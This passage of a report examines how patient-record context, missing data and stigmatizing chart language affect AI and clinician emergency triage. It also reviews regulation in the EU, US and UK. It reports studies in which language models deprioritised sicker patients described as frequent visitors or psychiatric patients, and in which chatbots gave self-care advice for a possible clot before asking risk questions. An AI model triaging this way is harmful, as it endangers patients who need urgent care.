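A record also contains remarks that can make a patient seem less deserving of attention. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern, a medical center in Dallas, tested how these remarks affect language models and published the study in *npj Digital Medicine*. UT Southwestern announced the results in October in *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), and Alexander (2026) describes the study in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*.

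The researchers took real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. Then they asked several models which patient should go first. With neutral clinical information, the models chose the patient who later got worse well over half the time. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again, trying 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons.

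Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department did harm in every model and at both hospitals. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, it moved the model's choice away from the patient who later got worse. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. Earlier studies reported racial bias in GPT-4, but they used invented cases rather than patients with known outcomes.

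A model could reasonably give such a label some weight if people who often come to the emergency department are less likely to have something serious on any one visit. The researchers added the label to the patient who did get worse, so a change in priority could only look harmful. A fuller test would add it to the other patient too and check whether the model made as many better choices as worse ones.

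The effect of wording is harder to justify medically. The researchers described patients in similar but neutral or stigmatizing terms, such as "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions" or "a frequent visitor." The stigmatizing version caused more harmful changes every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The two descriptions don't mean quite the same thing, since having several chronic illnesses is itself a reason for concern. But the consistent direction of the difference suggests that models respond to tone in a chart, as they do in patients' messages. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 details about patients, each in a favorable and an unfavorable form, and similarly found that they led to discriminatory triage.

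Alexander notes that staff, too, often take frequent visitors less seriously. The Kaiser audit gives some evidence against this, at least at the triage desk. Patients who had been to an emergency department in the past 30 days were 14% less likely than others to be under-triaged. But one recent visit is not the same as a reputation as a frequent visitor, and the nurse may not have seen a label identifying the patient as one.

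Jarrett and colleagues found large differences between models, and recommend that a hospital test any triage model on its own past patients before using it. Such a check could avoid two limits of their own test. Their test compared two patients at a time, whereas a nurse ranks a whole waiting room. They also added the labels to the summaries, so the test can't show how often real charts contain language that does this much harm.

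### When a true diagnosis points the wrong way

Correct, relevant facts can also mislead people. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and came in short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that needs different treatment.

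When a patient arrives, the triage nurse types a short reason for the visit, which the doctor can read before seeing the patient. In 4.1% of visits this reason mentioned heart failure, for example "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). The patients in the other visits also had heart failure, and the diagnosis was in both groups' records.

| Adjusted result | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
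|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Had a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Lung clot found in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Lung clot found within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last two rows are the most important. Clots were about equally common in both groups, but doctors found about one in five of the clots during the visit when the label was absent, and about one in fifteen when it was present. Ly and colleagues conclude that doctors probably fixed on heart failure and considered clots later. This is called anchoring, which means giving too much weight to an early piece of information.

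The evidence on testing is stronger than the evidence on missed clots. The group with the label had about 4,400 visits, and doctors found clots in 0.05% of them before adjustment, or about two patients. At the other group's rate, there would have been about eleven. The researchers compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for earlier clots, cancer, recent surgery and the severity of heart failure, but the record may not show everything the doctor saw, such as swelling in both legs, which would be a good reason to suspect heart failure. Some patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was acting up, in which case the patient's account, not the nurse's note, influenced the doctor.

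Still, the finding matters for software that summarizes a chart at the top of a message or an alert. A summary headed "heart failure" could direct a doctor away from a clot even if every word of it is true. Ly and colleagues suggest showing doctors the symptoms first instead of a diagnosis. COMPOSER-LLM's ranked list might also help because it shows several explanations, but nobody has tested whether doctors who see such a list miss fewer clots.

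### Which kinds of context helped?

These studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't give a single figure for the value of the record. They show where context made a difference and how much of that difference the evidence supports.

| Task | What the system or clinician also had | Change | How much to credit to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts with uncertain scores | Signs of sepsis in the notes | PPV from 25% to 36%, sensitivity about the same | Most of it, though the notes include doctors' suspicions |
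| The same | Signs of 18 look-alike conditions too | PPV from 25% to 58%, sensitivity the same | Unclear, because of the lenient count |
| Emergency triage by nurses | A calculated recommendation, partly from the problem list | Critical patients identified, from 79% to 83% | Unknown, perhaps little |
| Sorting portal messages | Problems, diagnoses, medicines, age and sex | Accuracy from 3 points lower to 3 points higher | No clear benefit, perhaps some for close pairs |
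| Choosing between two emergency patients | One stigmatizing detail | Up to 9.5% of choices changed for the worse | All of it, since nothing else changed |
| Testing breathless patients for lung clots | Heart failure named in the first line | Testing from 13.4% down to 8.8% | Probably most of it |

The clearest benefit came from notes that could explain worrying readings, in a system whose developers had chosen in advance which facts to look for and how much weight to give each. In PMR-Bench, the models received the structured record all at once, had to decide what mattered, and gained little from it. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same patients, so the difference may instead be due to the tasks or the models.

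None of the studies tested the kind of case in which a record should help most, such as the woman with the sore throat, whose chart contains one rare fact that makes a seemingly routine message an emergency. An inbox of 30 invented messages may not include any patient like her, and even in a large inbox, getting her case right would hardly change the average accuracy. To measure how much the record helps in such cases, researchers would need to collect many messages that look harmless without the chart, include enough patients whose charts show otherwise, and count how many of those patients the system finds.

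## What should a triage system do when it lacks the facts?

Even a system that can read patient records will sometimes lack a fact it needs. The record software may be down, or another hospital may have treated the patient. The system can then ask the patient, decline to rank the case, treat it as urgent, or bring in a person who can find out more.

### Ask the patient

Doctors have long relied on questions to diagnose patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, by Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one.

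Asking is harder by portal message, because each exchange can take hours and the questions have to go out together. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-up Question Generation For Enhanced Patient-Provider Conversations*, describe a system called FollowupQ that writes such a list. It runs a language model many times with different instructions:

1. Two runs read the record, one for medical history and one for medicines. Each picks out the entries that bear on the message and writes questions about them.
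2. Others list the most harmless and the most dangerous explanations for the symptoms, and write questions to rule out each one.
3. Others ask about details the patient left vague, such as when the symptoms began or what the patient has taken for them.
4. A final step removes duplicates and can cut the list to a set length.

The researchers tested FollowupQ on 150 real messages that clinicians had answered with questions, an average of 3.4 per message. They counted how many of these questions the software's list covered.

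| Method (all with the same small model, Llama 3 8B) | Questions written, on average | Clinicians' questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for questions | 11 | 35% |
| Direct request for 40 questions | 30 | 40% |
| FollowupQ | 36 | 62% |
| FollowupQ without duplicates | 22 | 57% |
| FollowupQ cut to ten questions | 10 | 42% |

In 34% of messages, the full list covered everything the clinician had asked. But few sick people will answer 36 questions, and the ten-question version lost a third of the coverage. Doctors also differ in what they ask, so a question the clinician didn't ask may still be a good one. No patients answered the questions, so the test doesn't show how many facts the system would recover. A current model would probably write better lists. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 5% to 8% over earlier methods from adding a structured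 database of medical knowledge.

Most of FollowupQ's coverage came from the questions meant to rule out dangerous explanations, and only about a tenth came from questions based on the patient's record. This is encouraging for a system that has lost access to the record.

Patients may still fail to pass on what a model needs, or to use what it tells them. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues summarize a randomized study of 1,298 members of the public by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford. Language models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

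Information can get lost in both directions. A user may leave out the detail that makes a symptom dangerous, as the volunteer with the "terrible" headache may have done. A model may also mention the right condition without convincing the user. The two percentages don't show how much each kind of loss contributes, and better questions would recover only what users leave out.

Chatbots also tend to give advice before they ask questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues wrote four cases that each open with a harmless-sounding message. In one, a patient writes "leg sore maybe pulled it", but turns out to have one swollen calf and two risk factors for a clot, a long ride and hormonal contraception. They ran each case once on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 runs, the model gave self-care advice in its first reply. For the sore leg, all three models suggested treatment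 for a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a clot.

A short instruction to first ask about whatever was most likely to change the urgency cut the 9 to 0, but the models didn't always ask the right question. In one case, a vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped her insulin, but only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply. The four cases were written to look harmless, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

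Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) ran a much larger test in *ELICITED*, using simulated patients that answered from real emergency department records. Eleven models played the triage nurse and could ask up to ten questions. After six questions, every model had learned about 53% of the facts available only from the patient. After ten, they had learned 58% to 68% of these facts, but only 43% to 57% of those about medical history and medicines. In that category, GPT-5.6 reached 54% and Claude Fable 5 reached 51%, both behind GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model.

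Many of the missing facts probably didn't matter. In the project's sample conversations, ten rounds of questions brought out 66% of all the facts but 86% of those that mattered for triage. But the models covered medical history and medicines least well, and those categories include recent chemotherapy. Instead of relying on the model to ask about it, a clinic could write the question in advance, so that every patient who reports a fever is asked about chemotherapy and other treatments that weaken the immune system.

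### Abstain

A system that abstains gives no ranking and leaves the case to a person. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, has a built-in test for when to abstain (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). The model fills gaps in the data with earlier values or averages, so a patient with few test results could get a falsely reassuring low score.

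Every hour, COMPOSER condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers. It then compares that list with two reference sets from its training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates

p = number of reference examples at least as unusual as the new reading ÷ number of reference examples in the set

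Suppose each set has 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples and 10 of the others are at least as unusual as the new reading, the two values are 0.03 and 0.01. COMPOSER treats a reading as familiar enough to score only if at least one value is above 0.05, so it marks this one as indeterminate and gives no score. The researchers took missing data into account when they chose the reference examples, so a reading with many gaps is more likely to be marked indeterminate.

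Across more than 6 million hourly readings, COMPOSER marked as indeterminate about 20% of those from patients without sepsis and about 8% of those from patients with sepsis. A patient can get a score an hour later, so abstaining usually delays a warning instead of preventing one. In the typical group of patients, only 1.1% of those with sepsis had every reading from the relevant period marked indeterminate.

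In intensive care at a second hospital, COMPOSER gave 85% fewer false alarms per hour than a simpler network without the test, but its PPV was almost the same (24.3% versus 23.0%). These figures are hard to reconcile, because an unchanged PPV would mean that true alarms fell by about the same proportion as false ones. COMPOSER also differed from the simpler network in other ways, so the test may not be the only cause of the reduction.

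The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate reading. In Physician's Weekly, Gabriel Wardi, one of the developers, compares such a reading to a physician saying "I'm not sure" and waiting for more data. Waiting makes sense in intensive care, where new results keep arriving. But it wouldn't make sense to send every indeterminate reading to a nurse, because a 20-bed unit would produce about five an hour, a quarter of its readings, compared with about 0.6 false alarms an hour.

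COMPOSER's test detects unusual data, but a message can look ordinary even when it lacks a crucial fact. Thousands of people write about a sore throat and a mild fever, so the message from the woman who had chemotherapy would pass. A triage system therefore also needs rules that specify which facts it must have for a given complaint. Epic's advice to discard first-hour sepsis scores until there is a blood count is one such rule.

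A system could also abstain when its confidence is low. Zhu and colleagues looked at cases in which a model gave one of the two least urgent levels to a patient whom the nurse had given one of the two most urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in these cases than when they agreed with the nurse. Most of the other models with enough such errors to compare were about as confident as when they agreed with the nurse, or more confident. A hospital would need to check that its own model is less confident when it makes such errors before using confidence to decide when the system should abstain.

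A system that abstains can also look for more information. Shashikumar and colleagues describe COMPOSER-LLM, which still rejects unfamiliar data but reads the patient's notes when a score is merely uncertain.

### Treat the unknown as urgent

If a missing fact could mean an emergency, the cautious choice seems to be to assume that it does. The more often facts are missing, the more false alarms this causes. Suppose the invented clinic, with 1,000 messages and 20 of them urgent, can't reach the patient's record for 100 of the messages. Flagging all 100 would raise the number of flags from 114 to about 203. Only about 2 of the 100 are urgent, so flagging them all would catch at most 2 more urgent patients, however badly the system does without the record. The PPV would fall from 14% to 8% and worsen alarm fatigue.

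The numbers are much larger for a national service such as NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent medical problems. The line received about 53,000 calls a day in July 2026, and 11.5% of the calls it triaged went to the ambulance service (NHS England, 2026). Suppose that NHS 111 triages every call and cannot get a needed record for 10% of them, or 5,300 a day. At the same 11.5% rate, about 610 of these callers would get an ambulance referral anyway. The table shows what different rules would add for the other 4,690.

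| Rule when the record is out of reach | Extra work per day |
|---|---|
| Send every caller an ambulance | 4,690 ambulance responses |
| Send an ambulance only if the missing fact could make the complaint an emergency (assumed to be 5% of these callers) | 235 ambulance responses |
| Have a nurse call everyone back, at ten minutes each | 782 hours, or about 98 eight-hour shifts |

Sending an ambulance to every caller without a record would delay help for people already known to be in danger. England had 832,089 ambulance incidents in May 2026, or about 26,800 a day, according to the NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026). The extra ambulances would add 17% to that number. The target average response time for category 2 emergencies, the second most urgent, is 18 minutes, but NHS England's *AQI Statistical Note* (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes 49 seconds for July. One in ten of these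 patients waited more than an hour.

The narrower rule would add less than 1%, which is far more realistic. Like the rule for when a look-up is worth making, it acts only on gaps that could change the decision. The nurse calls would also be manageable if spread across the country, though 98 shifts is a minimum because nurses can't spend every minute on calls.

### Bring in someone who can see the patient

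A nurse who calls back can ask follow-up questions, hear whether the patient is short of breath, and speak to someone else in the home. The nurse has to call soon, though, because urgent cases can get stuck in a call-back queue, as they did at the Cleveland Clinic health center.

Relatives can often see things about a patient that the nurse and the software can't. In England, Martha's Rule gives hospital patients and their families the right to request an urgent review by a different team if they think the patient is getting worse and staff aren't responding. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021 at 13. Staff can also request a review, and they are supposed to ask every patient at least daily whether they feel better or worse.

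Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July. More detailed figures, in NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), cover the first 13,481 calls:

| Who called | Calls | Share in which the patient was acutely deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
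| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. So nearly one in five of all calls led to a change in care for a patient who was getting worse. Many of the other calls were useful too, since 494 concerned a problem with a medicine or a delay in giving it.

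From June 2025, hospitals also recorded whether an early-warning score would have triggered a review. Among deteriorating patients who had a score from before the call, 81% had one that would not have triggered a review. Of these patients, 69% still had a transfer or another change in treatment. This is good evidence that families and staff notice things that the scores leave out. But it doesn't mean that the scores miss 81% of all deteriorating patients, because people have less reason to call when a high score has already brought a doctor to the bedside. There was also no comparison group, so the figures can't show how many of these patients would have received the same treatment later.

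The daily question also helped. It prompted 448 of the calls about deterioration, and 80% of those led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

So far, these calls have added little work. In March 2026 there were 1,180, or roughly five for each hospital site, in a country with about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month. That number may grow, since only about one person in three knows how to request a review, according to The Independent's *The 'life-saving' impact Martha's Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026). Healthcare Today reports that a pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts needed no extra clinical staff, but it brought only 69 calls in about half a year. The NHS plans to extend Martha's Rule to all emergency departments by March 2028, which will be a harder test of whether staff can handle the calls.

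Under Martha's Rule, a relative can only make a case more urgent, and software that triages messages could work the same way. It could treat a relative's worry as a reason to call the patient, but not let a relative's reassurance, which often influenced ChatGPT Health, cancel a call that the symptoms require.

### One message at night

Suppose the woman with the sore throat and mild fever writes at 10 p.m. Her clinic's record software is down until morning, so the system has no information about the chemotherapy she had ten days ago. To compare the possible responses, imagine 1,000 patients who send this message under the same conditions, 10 of whom have had recent chemotherapy.

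We assume that 80% of patients answer an automatic question within half an hour, and that a nurse can reach every patient, spending ten minutes on each. We also assume that when the software or a nurse asks about chemotherapy, 90% of patients who have had it say so, and no one else says they have.

| Response | Chemotherapy patients found that night | Other patients sent to emergency care | Nurse hours |
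|---|---|---|---|
| Ask by message | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain and leave the message for the morning staff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat every message as urgent | 10 | 990 | 0 |
| Have a nurse call everyone | 9 | 0 | 167 |
| Ask by message, then have a nurse call those who don't answer | 9 | 0 | 33 |

Sending an automatic question before nurses call finds as many patients as having a nurse call everyone, with a fifth of the work. If only 40% of patients answered the question, the nurses would need 100 hours, still less than the 167 needed to call everyone. Abstaining is the worst choice for these patients if nobody takes over before morning, although it may look cautious.

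None of the studies tested this combination, so the case for it rests on the costs above and on separate evidence for each part. Together they support the following order for a message like hers:

1. If the message itself describes an emergency, such as crushing chest pain, the system escalates at once.
2. Otherwise, it gives no reassurance yet. It asks the one or two questions that could make the complaint an emergency, and adds a short warning about when to call an ambulance. In their paper on CARE-Bench, Hua and colleagues similarly suggest that the best reply to a vague complaint may be a few targeted questions with brief precautions.
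3. If she reports chemotherapy, the system tells her to get emergency care now and alerts the nurse on call.
4. If she doesn't answer within half an hour, or isn't sure, the nurse calls her.
5. If the nurse can't reach her, the case stays urgent. The nurse keeps trying and tries her emergency contact.

A summary of the exchange would save the nurse from starting over. In the test by Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, when the instruction asked for a summary that the patient could read to a clinician, the models wrote one in 10 of 12 runs. They wrote none in the runs without that request.

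Some patients will answer wrongly, like those who said they did not have diabetes when their charts showed they did. So when the record software comes back in the morning, the system should check the charts of everyone who wrote overnight, including those who said they had not had chemotherapy.

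## What do current rules require a triage system to know?

A clinic could follow those five steps, but the law may not require them. Suppose an agent reads every portal message, moves the ones it rates as urgent to the top of the queue, and answers the routine ones itself. It can't open the chart, so it may tell the woman with the sore throat to take Tylenol and rest. In December 2026, the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom would mostly require someone to document the agent's inputs and manage its risks. None of the rules described below lists the patient facts that a triage system must be able to read, although a few come close.

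### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses, including systems that assess emergency calls, systems that set priorities for sending ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

A tool that assigns urgency levels in an emergency department clearly belongs in the high-risk category. The portal agent is harder to classify, because a clinic's inbox isn't an emergency service, even though some of its messages describe emergencies. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

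The agent would probably count as high-risk anyway, because the AI Act also gives that status to AI that is a medical device, if an outside body has to certify the device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring individual patients. Rating the urgency of symptoms very likely counts as a medical purpose, while separating billing questions from refill requests does not.

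Under Rule 11 of that regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa at least. It goes into class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Taken literally, the rule would put nearly all triage software in class III, since a missed infection can kill. The official EU guidance also considers how much the output shapes the decision, and so puts software that triages critically ill patients only in class IIb. From class IIa up, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that checks the maker's evidence. In December 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing Rule 11. Most class I software needs no outside certificate, so triage software moved into that class would usually fall outside this second route into the AI Act.

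Several articles affect what information a high-risk agent has. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test it to be relevant, representative enough and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The maker must also check the data for bias. A maker that trained its agent on a log of which messages staff forwarded would have trouble meeting these requirements, given what Mitchell Tang's team found about greetings and message length. Article 10 covers only the training and testing data, so it doesn't give the agent any facts about the patient who is writing.

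Article 26 comes closer, because it requires the deployer (here the clinic) to ensure that the input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. If the maker's instructions call for a list of medicines and the clinic never connects it, the clinic is in breach. But the maker defines the intended purpose. If the instructions describe a tool that rates the urgency of message text, a clinic that supplies only the text complies with Article 26. "Representative" is also an odd test for a single patient's data, because the word normally describes how well a set of people matches a larger group.

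A narrow purpose wouldn't excuse the maker entirely. Article 9 obliges it to identify foreseeable risks to health and reduce them, and it can easily foresee that some patients won't mention their chemotherapy. A regulator could reasonably ask what the maker did to reduce that risk.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid relying too much on its suggestions, and overrule or stop it. The clinic must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each output, so the clinic could argue that checking a sample of the agent's replies each morning is enough. That argument is weak if a reply could be fatal overnight, or if the nurse sees the label "routine" without knowing that the software never opened the chart, because she then has no way to notice what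 is missing.

### When do the EU duties start?

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for Annex III were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The duties for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain all the articles above.

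So these duties could apply to an emergency department's triage tool eight months before they apply to a portal agent that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. A hospital that installs an agent in 2027 may be able to run it for some time without meeting Article 26.

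Some rules already apply. Medical device law does not depend on the AI Act's timetable, so an agent that requires a certificate must have one now. Clinics must also take measures to help their staff understand the AI they use, a duty that the Omnibus softened but kept.

### When does the FDA treat triage software as a device?

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the FDA's reach. The agency explains where it draws the line in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it last revised on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but it tells makers which products the agency means to regulate. Software stays outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

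1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and doesn't replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. The professional can check the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

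Triage software usually fails the fourth condition because the decisions it supports are urgent. The FDA considers a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke from patient information and raises an alarm, and software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. One set of routine vital signs isn't normally a "pattern" under the first condition, so a program that adds up a single NEWS2 score could meet that condition and still fail the fourth.

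The FDA has not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), but the guidance gives examples that suggest what it means. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into care pathways for a professional to review, but it does intend to regulate software that does this for acute back pain after an injury. Software that predicts future cardiovascular events can also go unregulated, unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

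The portal agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, because both kinds of back pain arrive in the same inbox and the agent has to read a message to tell which kind it describes. But a clinic buys the agent to find messages that can't wait, which sounds time-critical. The third condition could also be a problem, because the FDA counts people as health professionals only if a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them to provide care. Medical assistants sort some of the messages at Mass General Brigham, and not all medical assistants would qualify.

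The replies that the agent sends by itself are simpler to classify, because software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device. The FDA may not have reviewed it, however. A separate FDA policy on software and mobile apps, which the guidance cites, has long listed functions that may be devices but on which the agency does not intend to enforce its rules. The list includes software that takes users through a questionnaire about symptoms and recommends the right type of health care facility. A chatbot that sends people to a clinic or an emergency room can closely resemble such software. The FDA is still deciding how to approach newer systems, and in August it asked for public comment on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

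For patient context, the most useful part of the guidance is its advice on meeting the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that makers name the medical information the software needs and explain how to obtain it. It also recommends that the output show the professional which expected inputs are missing, and that the software's recommendations rest on "inputs that do not omit material information". For the woman's message, software that followed this advice would show a note such as "medicines and recent treatment not available" beside the word "routine", and a nurse who saw the note could open the chart.

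But this advice is for software whose maker wants to keep it outside device regulation. A time-critical triage agent can't qualify, however clearly it shows what information is missing. Its maker would have to satisfy the FDA that the agent is safe and effective for its stated use, as Bayesian Health did for its sepsis alert. That review could be much more demanding, and a reviewer may well ask about missing data. But the guidance doesn't say which patient facts a triage device needs, and the maker again starts by choosing the stated use.

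### The disclosure rule that ends on December 28

A second federal rule covers the record software that supplies many of these tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified products that include a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it. The rule's broad definition of a predictive tool includes technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" (quoted in Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A tool that labels portal messages by urgency would meet this definition.

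According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the required facts include the tool's intended use, the uses it is not meant for, and whether it uses data on the patient's health status. A clinic could therefore look up whether a record vendor's triage tool uses such data, but the rule did not require the tool to use it.

ONC has now removed this requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the final rule, HTI-5, appeared on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28, except for a few amendments that start on January 1. As of early December, the requirement still applies, but only for a few more weeks. ONC had first proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to a letter by California Attorney General (2026) that compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. ONC dropped 14 in the end,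 but still removed the AI disclosures.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, sets out ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, complying with them discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal nondiscrimination rules. The first point is probably right, since a nurse with 40 messages is unlikely to stop to read about training data. But some public commenters pointed out that the main readers were the committees that choose and monitor a hospital's software, and they need to know before buying whether a tool reads the chart. A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract. A big health system will probably get them, but a small clinic has less leverage over its record vendor.

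ONC's other argument leaves a gap. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review. That leaves the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to find tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Because the rule is about inputs that might be unfair, it would not normally cover a missing list of medicines.

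The Joint Commission, the largest American hospital accreditor, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends that hospitals set up a governance process, find out whether a tool suits the patients they serve, monitor it after launch and report safety problems confidentially. A hospital that did all this well would probably discover that its agent misses chemotherapy patients. But hospitals don't have to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation, and it doesn't specify which facts a triage tool needs.

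### Device law and NHS safety standards in the United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under 2002 rules based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Under the 2002 rules, much triage software can go into class I, where makers declare their own compliance. The same agent could therefore need an outside certificate in Dublin and Belfast but not in Leeds. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents.

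In England, the NHS adds two safety standards for health software, which may do more than device law to reveal missing context. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*. DCB0129 requires makers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0160 requires the organization using the software to check that the maker complied, carry out its own clinical risk assessment and show that it manages the risks. Official guidance in the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* advises against adopting a product that fails to meet the standards.

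The central document is a hazard log. For the portal agent, one entry might read, "Patient with fever doesn't mention chemotherapy, and agent replies with self-care advice." The clinic would record how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and what the clinic has done to prevent it. The clinic might let the agent read the medicines list, add a fixed question about cancer treatment, or have a nurse see every message about fever. A clinical safety officer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

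This is a sensible method because it starts from the harm and works back to the facts that would prevent it, but it only covers hazards that someone thinks of. Two clinics with the same agent could write different logs, and a clinic could record the chemotherapy problem, note that "patients are advised to call if worse", and keep using the agent as before. The NHS is revising both standards, and its public consultation closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

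### Does privacy law keep the agent out of the chart?

For the most part, privacy law doesn't justify showing the software only the message, though a clinic might cite it as the reason.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in a similar form, allows the use of health data to provide care, as long as people bound by professional secrecy are responsible for that use. Clinics tend to worry about the data minimization principle in Article 5, which says personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. People tend to overlook the word "adequate", but Britain's privacy regulator tells organizations not to process personal data that are insufficient for their purpose. If the purpose is to judge how soon a feverish patient needs care, the message alone is arguably too little data, and the clinic could be in breach for reading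 too little of the chart.

Data minimization favors having the agent search the record for specific facts, such as cancer treatment in the past few months, over copying the whole record to a vendor whenever a patient reports a sore throat. This need not reduce accuracy much, since COMPOSER-LLM also worked by looking for chosen facts. The clinic would also have to assess the privacy risks in writing before launch, as the GDPR requires for large-scale use of health data.

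The GDPR is stricter about decisions the agent makes on its own. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. When such a decision uses health data, the clinic needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Telling a patient with a dangerous infection to stay home could well count as such a decision. Adding a nurse avoids these limits only if she makes the decision herself. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it, and the same reasoning might apply to a nurse who always accepts the agent's ranking. The UK loosened its version in 2025 but kept similar limits for health data. The limits also apply to an agent that reads only messages, because a message about symptoms is health data. In England, a 2015 law also requires health organizations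 to share information with others caring for the same patient when this would help the patient's care.

HIPAA, the main US privacy law for health care, has a "minimum necessary" standard that requires clinics to use, disclose and request no more patient information than a task needs. The exception for treatment covers only disclosures to a health care provider and requests by one. So if another hospital gave the woman her chemotherapy, her clinic can ask for the record, and the standard doesn't limit the request.

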